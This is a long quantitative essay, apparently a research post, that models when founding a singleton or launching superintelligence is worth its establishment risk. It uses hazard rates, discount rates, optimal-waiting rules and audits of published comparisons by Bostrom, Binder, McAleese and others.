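Caplan also estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25% if it falls to one. These figures are guesses, and part of the gap between the last two may reflect how countries come to merge, since a world united by conquest is already close to tyranny.

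The effect of the 25% on the comparison depends on when the danger comes. If it is spread evenly over the thousand years and continues at the same rate afterward, s is about 2.9% per century. That is almost three times the hazard the singleton removes in the base case, so the gamble never breaks even under either test. If the danger instead comes in the world government's early years and then passes, it belongs in p, and combining it with the original 10% gives an establishment risk of 32.5%. The gamble then breaks even after about 40 centuries and easily passes the duration test.

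Neither reading fits perfectly. A tyranny that collapses after a thousand years is not a permanent loss of humanity's potential, so 25% overstates the risk of existential catastrophe. But the estimate covers only totalitarianism, and a singleton could make other fatal mistakes.

*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, describes the problem as somewhat less pressing than the most urgent ones because a regime would have to get through several unlikely steps, such as dominating much of the world and then entrenching itself. This is much less reassuring about a singleton than about the world as it is, because founding a singleton means deliberately completing the first step.

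### Which kind of singleton?

Caplan was thinking of governments run by people, while *AGI and Lock-in* mainly describes institutions run by machines. A singleton's founders would have some choice between the two, and their choice would shift risk between p and s. If they fix its values permanently, later corruption is unlikely but nobody can correct a mistake, while leaving it open to change allows both correction and corruption.

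Suppose the permanent version has an establishment risk of 15% and no hazard of its own, while the correctable version has an establishment risk of 8% and an s of 0.2% per century. With the base case's other inputs, the correctable singleton breaks even with the status quo after 10.6 centuries, and the permanent one after 16.4. The permanent singleton doesn't overtake the correctable one until about century 40. But its expected duration is 8,500 centuries, against about 440 for the correctable one, so it does far better on the duration test despite its higher establishment risk.

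Uncertainty about s also affects the duration test, and here it favours the gamble because the singleton might turn out to be very safe. If s is equally likely to be zero or 0.5% per century, its mean is 0.25%, which gives a break-even risk of 74% in the base case. Averaging the expected durations instead, as with an uncertain baseline hazard, gives 98%. Even if the chance that s is negligible were only 20%, the break-even risk would be at least 95%. Anyone who applies the duration test therefore relies heavily on the argument for lock-in, even if they only half believe it.

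The founders might not have to choose once and for all. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an institution could start with only enough stability to last a few decades, then add more as people became surer of what they wanted. It could also resist every source of change except a few that its founders endorsed, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. If s began at 0.5% per century and halved every century, the singleton's own hazard would total only 0.72% over all time, about the same as adding 0.7 percentage points to a one-time risk.

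## Discounting and the value of each outcome

The duration test has so far weighted every century equally, which is why it permits such high risks. In the base case, half of the gamble's expected centuries are more than 6,900 centuries away. People who care less about such distant centuries will accept only a smaller establishment risk, as will people who think a failed founding could be worse than extinction.

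### Adding a discount rate

The discount rate, δ, is how quickly a benefit loses weight because it comes later, apart from any risk that it never comes. At a constant rate, a benefit t centuries away has a weight of e^(−δt). At 0.1% a year, or 0.1 per century, the weight halves about every 690 years. At 3% a year, it halves about every 23 years, and a benefit a century away has only 5% of its full weight.

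To find the discounted value of a future, multiply each stretch of time by the chance of surviving to it and by its weight. Both shrink exponentially, so their rates add:

∫₀^∞ e^(−λt)·e^(−δt) dt = 1/(λ + δ).

Declining the gamble is therefore worth 1/(λ0 + δ), and taking it is worth (1 − p)/(λ1 + δ). Setting the two equal gives

p* = (λ0 − λ1)/(λ0 + δ).

The table shows the result for the base case and for the 9.1% per century implied by Ord's estimates without AI. The residual hazard is 0.01% per century in both columns.

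| Discount rate, per year | Break-even risk, baseline hazard 1% per century | Break-even risk, baseline hazard 9.1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 49.5% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 9.0% | 48% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| 3% | 0.33% | 2.9% |

In the base case, a 10% establishment risk stops being acceptable once the discount rate passes about 0.09% a year. At 0.1%, declining the gamble is worth 9.1 discounted centuries. A successful singleton is worth 10.0, only 0.9 more, because even perfect safety forever is worth no more than that at this rate. A 10% risk of failure lowers the gamble's expected value to 9.0, slightly less than the value of declining.

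Discounting does not affect the survival test. Both worlds reach the horizon on the same date, so the same discount factor applies to each and cancels, leaving the break-even horizon at 10.6 centuries.

### Background risk works like a discount rate

Splitting the hazards into their parts turns the formula into

p* = (m − s)/(m + b + δ).

The background risk and the discount rate enter the calculation only as a sum. Someone who refuses on principle to discount, but thinks every possible world faces an unpreventable risk of 10% per century, should therefore accept the same 9% establishment risk as someone who discounts at 0.1% a year and expects no such risk.

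Opponents of longtermism, the view that the best actions are usually those that most benefit the far future, sometimes argue that later benefits matter less simply because they are later. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad suggests that these opponents may not need this argument, because far-future benefits are already unlikely to arrive if existential risk is high.

In the singleton comparison, this works only for risks that a singleton could not remove. The removable hazard, m, appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so raising it raises the break-even risk.

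### The Stern Review and double counting

*Discounting for climate change*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, compares the annual rates at which several well-known publications discount future well-being. The rates range from zero in a French government report to 2% in a paper by Weitzman. The lowest rate above zero is 0.1%, from the British government's 2006 Stern review of the economics of climate change.

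Stern chose a discount rate of 0.1% to represent the chance that humanity will become extinct in any given year, not because he thought later lives mattered less. This implies a risk of about 9.5% over a century. Using the rate as δ alongside λ0 therefore counts the risk of extinction twice. It also assumes that no singleton could reduce Stern's risk, because δ stays the same after a successful founding.

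This mistake has a large effect. Adding Stern's rate to the base case as a discount rate lowers the break-even risk from 99% to 9%. If the same figure instead replaces the baseline hazard, with no discounting, the break-even risk is 99.9%. Someone who thinks a singleton could not prevent the extinctions Stern had in mind should count them only in b.

Bostrom gives the same warning about individuals. People may prefer to have good things early because they could die before the later ones arrive, but a model that already includes death rates shouldn't discount for that reason too.

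Official discount rates also combine several things. According to the consultancy Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020), the British government's guide to appraising policies, the Green Book, uses 3.5% a year for projects of up to 30 years and lower rates after that. The formula is

r = δ + L + μg,

where δ is pure time preference, the practice of giving well-being less weight merely because it comes later. Oxera's *Social time preference rate for use in long term discounting* (2002) calls L "changing life chances". It allows for the danger that people will not be around to benefit, which the hazard rates already cover. The last term, μg, reflects economic growth, because an extra pound is worth less to people who are richer. The duration test counts centuries of life, not pounds, so this term doesn't belong in it either.

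Only the pure rate should go into the singleton formula. In Greaves's inputs for the Green Book, growth accounts for 2 percentage points of the 3.5% discount rate, which leaves 1.5% for δ and L together. In the base case, the break-even risk would be 0.28% using the full 3.5% and 0.66% using 1.5%. Removing L would raise the break-even risk further.

### Should later lives count for less?

The main argument against pure time preference is impartiality. If two people have equally bad headaches in different years, curing one seems just as valuable as curing the other. Greaves lists many economists and philosophers who accept this, including Henry Sidgwick and Frank Ramsey.

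She also describes an argument by the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose that Sarah could live in this century or the next, that she would be slightly better off in the next, and that everyone else would be equally well off either way. It seems clearly better for her to live later, since she would benefit and nobody would be worse off. But with a positive discount rate, that outcome can count as worse.

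Discounting also leads to odd judgements about the past. If the same rate applies in both directions, deaths long ago were worse than deaths today. If it applies only to the future, people can foresee regretting their own decisions. Greaves imagines a man named Ben who discounts future pleasure by 60% a day but does not discount past pleasure. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday. By Wednesday, both days count equally for him and he wishes he had waited. Greaves thinks this kind of regret is arguably less serious than making a plan one knows one will later try to reverse.

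Defenders of discounting often appeal to partiality. Most people think they may care more about friends and family than about strangers, so perhaps a generation may favour itself and its near descendants. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, criticise Stern for ignoring this view, which they trace to David Hume and think is close to public attitudes around the world. The usual reply is that future well-being can be just as valuable even if nobody has a duty to maximise value. On that view, the 99% threshold describes which gambles have the best expected result, but people could still be entitled to refuse them.

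Partiality is also a poor argument for a constant discount rate. People may care more about their grandchildren than about strangers 5,000 years from now, but hardly anyone cares more about strangers in century 50 than about strangers in century 51. At a constant 3% a year, the earlier strangers count 20 times as much as the later ones. If the weight of future people instead falls at 3% a year at first, then levels off at one-hundredth of the weight of people today, the base case's break-even risk is 98.7%, because one-hundredth of the value of an extremely long future is still large.

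Another argument is that impartiality demands too much of the present generation. Greaves reports a calculation by the economist Kenneth Arrow in which, under seemingly plausible assumptions, a zero discount rate would require people to save more than two-thirds of their income for descendants who would probably be richer anyway. The singleton case is more extreme because, under the duration test, people should accept up to a 99% chance of catastrophe in their own lifetimes. But Arrow's result depends on assumptions about how quickly extra income loses its value and how fast technology improves, and some economists change those assumptions instead of discounting.

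Two other arguments for discounting carry less weight here. The first is that without discounting, an endless future can have infinite value, which makes futures hard to compare. Greaves cites Partha Dasgupta's reply that even a tiny positive rate would solve this, and in the base case the hazards already keep the expected values finite. The second is that governments should respect their citizens' preferences, and citizens discount the future. But nearly everyone who could gain from a lasting singleton has not been born and cannot vote.

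People who are unsure about the right discount rate cannot simply average the answers, because the result depends on the year in which they assume the rival views value life equally. Suppose someone is 90% confident in a rate of 3% a year and 10% confident in zero. If a year of life today has the same value on both views, the break-even risk is about 99%, because the future is worth so much more at a zero rate. If the views agree instead about the value of a year of life 1,000 years from now, the present is enormously valuable at the 3% rate, and the break-even risk falls to about 0.33%. Greaves describes a similar dispute in economics, in which Weitzman averaged present values and got a rate that falls over time, while Christian Gollier averaged future values and got one that rises.

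### If later centuries are worth more or less

Even without discounting, centuries need not all be equally valuable. *High risk, low reward* considers linear growth, in which the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first and the hundredth is worth a hundred times as much. The expected value of a future is then proportional to 1/λ², so the break-even risk is

p* = 1 − (λ1/λ0)².

The break-even risk is 99.99% in the base case. If a civilisation spread through space at a constant speed in every direction, its value might grow with the cube of time, and the break-even risk would be 99.999999%. Total utilitarianism supports this kind of growth because it adds up everyone's well-being, and a larger population has more well-being in total. On an average view, a larger population adds no value unless people's lives also improve.

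Thorstad cautions against assuming rapid growth. The best demographic models project that the human population will shrink, and greater wealth doesn't make people proportionally happier. He considers endless exponential growth implausible. At 2.1% a year from today's level, income per person would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries. In the singleton formula, exponential growth acts as a negative discount rate, so without discounting, value growth of 0.01% per century would make a successful singleton infinitely valuable.

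Growth offsets only some of the effect of discounting. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, linear growth raises the break-even risk from 9% to about 17%, which is enough to make the base-case gamble acceptable. At a discount rate of 3%, linear growth raises the break-even risk from 0.33% to only 0.66%.

The value of extra centuries might also diminish. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately. If the value of humanity's future is the square root of how long it lasts, a future must last four times as long to be twice as good, and the break-even risk is

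p* = 1 − √(λ1/λ0).

This gives a threshold of 90% in the base case. If another power replaces the square root, that power becomes the exponent in the formula. Bostrom cites health research in which the value people place on their own remaining years is roughly the number of years raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85. Those powers would give thresholds of 95% to 98%, though applying them to a species is only an analogy.

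The 90% figure leaves out the 2,000 centuries that *Homo sapiens* has already lived. If the square root applies to our entire history, the threshold rises to 98%. The next hundred centuries are a small addition to such a long past, so their value diminishes only slightly.

A ceiling on value has a much stronger effect. Suppose a future of T centuries is worth 1 − e^(−T/K), so that its value approaches 1 but never exceeds it. The break-even risk is then

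p* = (λ0 − λ1)/(λ0 + 1/K).

This is the discounting formula with 1/K in place of δ. If K is ten centuries, a future of that length has 63% of the greatest possible value, and the break-even risk is 9%, the same as at a discount rate of 0.1% a year. Someone with no pure time preference could accept this if they believed, for example, that humanity has a limited number of great things to achieve and that later centuries would mostly repeat them.

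### If failure is worse than extinction

The formulas so far assign a value of zero to a failed founding. That is reasonable if everyone dies, but a singleton could also keep billions of people in misery for as long as a good one would have kept them happy. Let k measure how bad the average failure is compared with how good success would be. The expected value of the gamble without discounting becomes (1 − p − kp)/λ1, and the break-even risk is

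p* = (1 − λ1/λ0)/(1 + k).

If failure is exactly as bad as success is good, k is 1 and the break-even risk in the base case is 49.5%. A 10% establishment risk is acceptable if k is below 8.9.

A small chance of something terrible can dominate this average. If nine failures in ten are extinctions and the tenth is a tyranny 100 times as bad as success is good, k is 10 and the break-even risk falls to 9%. People who give suffering much more weight than happiness could accept a ratio like that. The strictest version of their view counts only suffering, so it assigns no positive value to success and the formula doesn't apply. People who hold that version would have to compare the total suffering each choice leads to.

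Declining the gamble could also lead to a terrible outcome, since a tyranny might arise in a world of many powers. With constant hazards, every world eventually suffers a catastrophe. Without discounting, if every catastrophe had an equally bad aftermath whenever it happened, that aftermath would count equally against both choices, and the break-even risk would return to 99%. The lower figures therefore hold only if failed foundings are worse than the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. There is some reason to think they would be, because a failed singleton may have the power to keep its victims alive and prevent anyone from rescuing them.

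### A safe singleton that governs badly

A singleton could also protect humanity well and still make life worse. Let Q be the value of a century after a successful founding divided by the value of a century without one. The break-even risk becomes

p* = 1 − (1/Q)·(λ1 + δ)/(λ0 + δ).

Bostrom's paper uses the same kind of ratio for the quality of individual lives. The table applies it to the base case, with failure again worth zero. "None" means the singleton would not be worth founding even if founding it carried no risk.

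| Quality ratio (Q) | No discounting | 0.1% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.5% | 54.5% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 99.1% | 17% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 99% | 9.0% | 0.33% |
| 0.95 | 98.9% | 4.2% | none |
| 0.5 | 98% | none | none |

Without discounting, the quality of life under a singleton hardly matters, because a successful singleton multiplies expected duration by 100. Life could be almost 90 times worse under it and a 10% establishment risk would still be acceptable. At a discount rate of 3% a year, whether the gamble is worth taking depends almost entirely on quality. Life would have to be about 11% better to justify the same risk, compared with only about 1% better at a discount rate of 0.1%.

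Bad government of this kind does not belong in the survival figures, because the people living under it have survived. Suppose that 30% of successful foundings produce a singleton under which life is worth one-fifth as much as it would have been without one. Counting these cases as existential catastrophes would raise the establishment risk from 10% to 37% and the break-even horizon from 10.6 centuries to 47, but it would treat lives of some value as worth nothing. It is better to keep p at 10% and use the average quality, 0.76. The break-even risk is then 98.7% without discounting, but at a discount rate of 0.1% a year the singleton isn't worth founding at all.

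At some point, bad government becomes a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, which is an existential catastrophe by definition. The survival test requires choosing that point, and people will disagree about where it is. An expected-value calculation avoids the choice, as long as it gives each outcome its proper value and counts it only once. The result is the same whether a permanent tyranny worth 5% of a good future is counted as a failure that retains 5% of the value or as a success of very low quality.

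## When the gamble can be postponed

Founding a singleton now may be better than never founding one but worse than founding one later. Waiting gives people time to make the founding safer, but it also exposes them to the baseline hazard for longer. If the base case's 10% establishment risk fell by about a tenth each year, the best time to found the singleton would be 46 years from now, and the total risk, including the danger of waiting, would be about 0.56%.

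### The rule for waiting

Bostrom cites a minimalist model of this trade-off by Binder (2021). The only goal in the model is to reach a permanently safe world. Let p(t) be the establishment risk if the founding happens at time t. Humanity reaches safety only if it survives until t and the founding then succeeds, which has probability

W(t) = e^(−λ0·t)·[1 − p(t)].

Waiting a little longer, for a time dt, shrinks the first factor by a fraction λ0·dt. It raises the second by a fraction −p′(t)·dt/[1 − p(t)], where −p′(t) is the speed at which the establishment risk is falling. Waiting therefore helps as long as

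−p′(t)/[1 − p(t)] > λ0.

The left side is the proportional gain in the chance of success. If a year of work cuts the establishment risk from 10% to 9%, the chance of success rises from 90% to 91%, a proportional gain of 1.1%. The base case's hazard is only 0.01% a year, so waiting that year is well worth it.

Now suppose the establishment risk falls exponentially at a rate k, so that p(t) = p0·e^(−kt). Then −p′ equals k·p, and the two sides of the rule balance when k·p = λ0·(1 − p). Solving for p gives

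p = λ0/(λ0 + k).

This is the risk worth taking at the best date for the gamble. If the present risk is higher, people should wait for it to fall to this level. If it is already lower, they should act now.

In Binder's example, the hazard is 0.1% a year and safety progress is 10% a year, which makes the acceptable risk about 1%. If the hazard is 1% a year instead, the acceptable risk rises to about 9%. The base case has a hazard of 0.01% a year, so its acceptable risk is about 0.1%. The table shows the base case with k at 10% a year.

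| Years of waiting | Chance of catastrophe while waiting | Establishment risk at the founding | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| 46 | 0.46% | 0.1% | 0.56% |
| 100 | 1.0% | below 0.001% | 1.0% |

About nine-tenths of the benefit comes in the first 20 years. The exact date matters little after that, since the total risk is 0.80% after 30 years and 0.62% after 60.

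The rule compares each date only with the dates just before and after it, so it can miss a better date further off. Suppose safety work achieves nothing for 20 years and then a discovery halves the establishment risk. Following the rule would mean acting today, but waiting for the discovery would cut the total risk from 10% to 5.2%. A similar problem affected Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* (2024), which adds pauses for safety work to Charles Jones's model of the choice between economic growth and existential risk. According to an August 2025 update, the code had found local optima instead of global ones, and with new code, pauses are worth taking for some inputs.

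### Why a lasting hazard eventually justifies the gamble

Binder claims that if the hazard never drops below some fixed level above zero, people should eventually take the gamble, however dangerous it is. A world that waits forever is certain to suffer a catastrophe, so even a 1% chance of successfully founding a singleton is better.

The same reasoning limits how long people should wait. Even if waiting for a time t made the founding perfectly safe, the chance of reaching safety would be e^(−λ0·t). Acting today gives a chance of 1 − p0, so waiting cannot be worthwhile for longer than −ln(1 − p0)/λ0, which is 10.5 centuries in the base case. Allowing for the residual hazard raises this limit to 10.6 centuries, the same as the break-even horizon for the now-or-never choice.

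Binder's claim depends on the hazard lasting. If the danger would pass without a singleton, the world might become safe while people wait, and founding a singleton would never be worthwhile if doing so were risky enough.

The claim also assumes that only the chance of reaching safety counts and that the time before then has no value. Under the duration test, an establishment risk that stayed above the base case's 99% threshold would never be worth taking. The claim also leaves out failures worse than extinction.

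### Why self-interested actors accept more risk

Binder points out that most actors care more about their own survival, or the survival of their ideals, than about humanity's. A government can fall in a war that humanity survives, so it faces a higher hazard. If it puts its own hazard at 1% a year while humanity's is 0.1%, it will accept an establishment risk of about 9%, even though 1% would be best for humanity.

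Individuals have even less reason to wait. In Bostrom's model of people alive today, the death rate is 2.5% a year before superintelligence and far lower after a successful launch. If safety improves by 10% a year, launching at a risk of about 19% maximises their life expectancy. This is nearly 200 times the acceptable risk for humanity in the base case.

Binder infers that publishing a safety technique could increase existential risk. Suppose the technique lowers the establishment risk from 12% to 5%. The government above would now go ahead, although humanity would still do better to wait. But publication makes matters worse only if someone more careful would otherwise have acted first, or if the government would not have acted at all. If the government would have acted anyway once the risk fell to 9%, the technique makes establishment safer.

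### How much danger builds up during a delay

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower this by about one percentage point. Using Ord's estimates, he put the combined risk from nuclear war, environmental damage and natural causes at about 0.003% a year. On these figures, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

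McAleese acknowledges that his figures are very uncertain, but argues that they need only be within a factor of ten because the risks differ so much in size. That is a fair defence when the ratio is 300 to 1. He is less convincing when he concludes that people could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without a significant build-up of state risk, since his own figures imply a risk of about 3% over that period. On his figures, waiting that long is also unnecessary, because if the AI risk fell by one percentage point a year, it would be gone in 50 years, and state risk over that time would be only about 0.16%.

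Other new technologies weaken the case for delay. Again using Ord's estimates, McAleese puts the combined risk from engineered pandemics and other human-made threats at about 8% this century. He treats these as transition risks. An aligned superintelligence could help humanity through those transitions if it came first, but if it came last, humanity would have to get through them unaided and then face the AI transition as well. McAleese therefore thinks speeding up AI might lower total risk if the other transition risks are larger than AI risk or growing.

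The value of another year's delay, however, depends on how much each risk changes in that year, so comparing the totals is misleading. Spread evenly over a century, the other transitions add less than a tenth of a percentage point of risk a year, while McAleese expects safety research to remove a whole point, so delay is still clearly better at first.

The advantage of waiting shrinks if research has diminishing returns. Suppose the AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 2% of its current value each year, which is one percentage point in the first year. If the state risks are the only other risks, the best wait is about 290 years. Adding the risks from the other transitions, spread evenly over time, shortens it to about 120 years.

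Such transitions might instead come suddenly. Suppose one with a 1 in 30 risk is due in ten years, when AI risk would have fallen to 40% on McAleese's figures. Building the superintelligence just before the transition would be better than building it just after. Waiting through the transition would be better only if people then waited about two more years, for AI risk to fall enough to offset the risk from the transition.

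McAleese prefers differential technological development, Bostrom's term for slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. This would lower the hazard during the delay, giving people more time to make AI safe. But it takes a great deal of coordination, which is difficult in a world of many powers.

### Fast and slow safety progress

Bostrom calculated the best waiting times for people alive today, assuming that the risk of a launch falls by a fixed percentage each year. The table gives his results for two starting risks, alongside the equivalent for humanity in the base case.

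| Fall in risk each year | People alive today, 20% starting risk | People alive today, 80% starting risk | Humanity, base case (10% starting risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no wait | no wait | no wait |
| 0.1% | no wait | no wait | 96 years |
| 1% | no wait | 14.3 years | 231 years |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 13.8 years | 44 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years | 9.4 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.9 years | 3.4 years |
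| 99% | 9.5 months | 1.1 years | 1.8 years |

(The 10% row gives 44 years instead of 46 because Bostrom's percentages are falls over a full year, while k is a continuous rate.)

Both very fast and very slow progress in reducing the establishment risk favour an early launch. With fast progress, the risk soon becomes so small that waiting longer gains little, while slow progress reduces it too little to justify the danger or the deaths in the meantime. The best wait is longest at rates in between, reaching about 380 years in the base case when the risk falls by about 0.25% a year. If the risk falls by less than 0.09% a year, waiting isn't worthwhile.

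The death rate in Bostrom's model is 250 times the hazard rate in the base case, so his advice to launch early doesn't apply to humanity as a whole.

### When discounting changes sign

Discounting can make waiting either more or less attractive. It reduces the value of the long future that success would bring, compared with the years that people might soon lose if the founding fails, which favours delay. But if life would also be better after a success, discounting makes that improvement worth less the later it comes, which favours acting sooner.

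Bostrom finds that the second effect wins once the improvement is large enough. Rearranging his formula shows that the changeover happens when the quality of life after success, divided by the quality before, is

Q = 1 + (λ0 − λ1)/k.

In his model of existing people, death rates replace the hazards. For discounting to favour an earlier launch, life after success must be at least 23% better if safety improves by 10% a year, and about 3.4 times as good if safety improves by only 1% a year.

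With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, a 3% annual discount rate lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3 if life would be no better after success. If life would be twice as good, the same rate shortens the best wait from 9.2 years to 6.7.

The effect is stronger in the base case, because the hazard is so small that almost any improvement in the quality of life reverses it. At a discount rate of 3%, the best wait rises from 46 years to 49 if life would be no better under the singleton, but falls to zero if life would be twice as good. Someone who discounts and expects a much better life may therefore accept the 10% risk today, even though waiting would nearly eliminate it.

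### Pausing once the system exists

The models so far assume that safety improves at the same rate throughout the wait. Bostrom expects much faster progress just after people build a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself rather than weaker predecessors, and perhaps use it to help with the research. He supposes that progress is very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about a year, back to its earlier rate for several years, and then very slow.

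In this model, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years once the system exists. The timing of such a short pause matters greatly. If a 10% risk falls by 70% a year, six months of work cuts it to 5.5%. If it falls by 10% a year, the same six months cut it only to 9.5%. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He finds that it can even be worth hurrying through the earlier stage to sooner reach the one where work reduces risk faster.

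But the pause is short mainly because people's lives are short. According to Bostrom's basic formula without discounting, if the risk is falling by 70% a year, people alive today should wait until it reaches about 2%. Once progress slows to 2% a year, they should accept any risk below about 54%. At that slow rate, humanity in the base case should accept a risk of only about 0.5%. If the rapid progress ended with a 5% risk remaining, humanity would do best to wait about another 115 years.

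The hazard might not stay so low during the pause. Bostrom warns that systems just short of superintelligence could let more people make biological weapons or raise the stakes between countries enough to start a major war. If the base case's hazard rose to 1% a year while safety improved at 10% a year, the best wait would drop from 46 years to about 11 months. He also notes that a medical breakthrough that greatly reduced death rates would give people alive today more reason to wait.

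### Testing before the founding

Waiting can also reveal how dangerous the system is. In Bostrom's model, nobody knows the initial risk, which is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance that the system fails a test equals its risk at that moment.

The average of the seven possible risks is 50%. If researchers ran a single test at the start, a pass would lower their estimate to about 20% and a failure would raise it to about 80%. Such tests are good at identifying terrible systems, but Bostrom notes that they usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

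When tests are available, the best plan is to launch sooner if the results are good and wait longer if they are bad. Bostrom finds that this always improves the expected outcome compared with the best fixed pause, sometimes by shortening the wait and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch. In most of his scenarios, the expected delay is still short.

The improvement depends on decision-makers being willing to act on a bad result. The model also treats each test as independent evidence. If a flaw in the tests let a dangerous system pass one, the same flaw might let it pass the next, so a run of passes would be much less reassuring than the model implies.

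### If the pause does not hold

Economists use real options theory to decide when to make an investment that is hard to reverse. Tan notes in *The Suicide Region* that the standard theory recommends delay when the technology is very uncertain. Yet the United States and China, Tan observes, are accelerating their investment in AI while acknowledging that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan explains this as a preemption game, in which each side moves early because the other might move first.

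A rival can be added to the waiting rule. Suppose that in each year of waiting there is a chance μ that a rival founds a singleton first, with an establishment risk of p_r, and that its success would be as good as one's own. Waiting then helps as long as

k·p > λ0·(1 − p) + μ·(p_r − p).

The last term is the chance of being overtaken multiplied by the extra risk the rival would run. In the base case, with k at 10% a year, a 2% annual chance of being overtaken by a rival with a constant 20% risk shortens the best wait from 46 years to about 11. If the chance is 10% a year, there is no point in waiting. But if the rival is as safe as oneself, the last term is zero and the threat of being overtaken gives no reason to hurry.

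Bostrom considers several ways to pause. A developer that is ahead could use its lead to work on safety. This needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but he thinks the leading developers are at most a few months ahead. A government could impose a longer moratorium, though work might then move abroad or into the military. An international ban could last even longer, but countries might cheat, and he worries that the enforcement system could become totalitarian. An authority strong enough to stop every rival would already be close to a singleton, so founding it would also carry an establishment risk.

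A pause could also last too long. Bostrom suggests that whoever controls the date may always have a reason to delay a little longer, especially if they face no competitors. In the base case, waiting 46 years offers an expected future of about 9,940 centuries if the founding then goes ahead, compared with 9,000 for acting now. If the pause becomes permanent, the expected future is only 100 centuries. Under the duration test, the delay is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 10%.

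### If safety does not improve

Researchers might make the founding safer only up to a point. Suppose 8 percentage points of the base case's 10% risk come from problems that research cannot fix, while the other 2 points shrink at a rate of 10% a year. The best wait is about 31 years, but it lowers the total risk only to 8.4%.

Delay could even raise the establishment risk. McAleese worries about a "hardware overhang", in which computing power becomes so cheap that many groups can afford to build a superintelligence. Some would have no money for safety work, and having more competitors would make coordination harder. Bostrom adds that if computing and algorithms kept improving during a pause in AI development, progress afterwards could be dangerously abrupt. War could also end the cooperation that careful development needs. If such changes raised the establishment risk faster than research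 lowered it, delay would increase the danger of founding the singleton as well as the danger of waiting.

When the hazard is low, though, waiting to see whether safety improves adds little risk. If people in the base case waited ten years and made no progress, the total risk would rise only from 10% to 10.09%. If the establishment risk instead fell at 10% a year, the total would drop to 3.8%. The ten-year wait would be worthwhile even if the chance of that progress were only about 1.5%, provided they could still act afterwards.

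## Checking published comparisons against their inputs

Two recent papers give very different limits on how much risk to accept from superintelligence. In Bostrom's go/no-go model, launching superintelligence immediately raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. In the April 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, a planner acting for humanity should refuse any immediate risk above 0.28%. One change to each model brings both limits to 44%, so most of the difference comes from the inputs.

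### How to audit a comparison

The first step in checking a comparison is to list its inputs: whose survival counts, the time horizon, the hazard on each path and how long it lasts, the discount rate, the value of a failure, and whether people can wait. An input that a paper never mentions still has a value. For example, a model without discounting has a discount rate of zero, and omitting what follows a failure usually means counting it as worth nothing.

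The next step is to recompute the published result from the listed inputs. If the results don't match, there is either a mistake, like Thorstad's 160 centuries that should have been 16, or an input missing from the list.

The next step is to change one input at a time and find the threshold at which the verdict changes, so that readers can consider whether the true value might lie beyond it. The table lists these thresholds for the base case, using the duration test and a 10% establishment risk.

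| Input | Base case | The gamble stops being worth taking if |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | none | it is shorter than 21.7 centuries |
| Baseline hazard | 1% per century | it is below 0.011% per century |
| Residual hazard | 0.01% per century | it is above 0.9% per century |
| How long the baseline hazard lasts | forever | it falls to the residual level within 10.6 centuries |
| Discount rate | zero | it is above 0.09% a year |
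| Value of failure | zero | failure is over 8.9 times as bad as success is good |
| Waiting | impossible | people can wait, and the establishment risk falls by more than 0.09% a year |

The verdict would stay the same if the baseline hazard were 90 times lower, provided the hazard lasted. A discount rate of 0.1% would reverse the verdict. A critic of this gamble should therefore focus less on the size of the present danger and more on how long it will last, how much the far future counts and whether waiting would help.

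Whose survival counts has no row because it isn't a number. Changing it means replacing both hazards.

### Bostrom's go/no-go model

The model counts only people alive today, applies no discounting, gives failure a value of zero and doesn't allow waiting. Its result is easy to reproduce from the two life expectancies: 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%. The 1,400-year figure assumes an annual death rate of about 0.05% to 0.08%, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries.

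The baseline hazard here is 1/40, or 2.5% a year. This is a person's annual chance of dying, usually from something connected with ageing, and it has almost nothing to do with the chance that humanity dies out. An extinction hazard of 2.5% a year would mean a 92% chance of extinction within a century. If someone mistakenly put both of Bostrom's death rates into the survival test, a gamble with a 10% risk would appear to break even after 4.3 years, compared with 10.6 centuries in the base case.

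The next table changes the model's inputs. The first five changes are separate, and the sixth combines three of them.

| Change | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Extra years count for less as life gets longer | 93% |
| Failure is as bad as success is good | 49% |
| A 3% annual discount rate | 44% |
| Success adds only 20 years of life | 33% |
| Humanity's survival counts, with the base case's hazards | 99% |
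| Bad failure, 3% discounting and only 20 extra years together | 7.6% |

(The second row values a life at its length raised to the power 0.74, based on a typical estimate that Bostrom takes from health economics.)

None of the separate changes would make a 10% risk unacceptable. For one change alone to do so, the discount rate would have to reach about 22% a year, or success would have to add less than 4.4 years to the average life. Any two of the three changes in the last row leave the break-even risk at 15% or more, but all three together bring it below 10%. Changing one input at a time can therefore make a result look more robust than it is, so it's worth also testing the plausible unfavourable values together.

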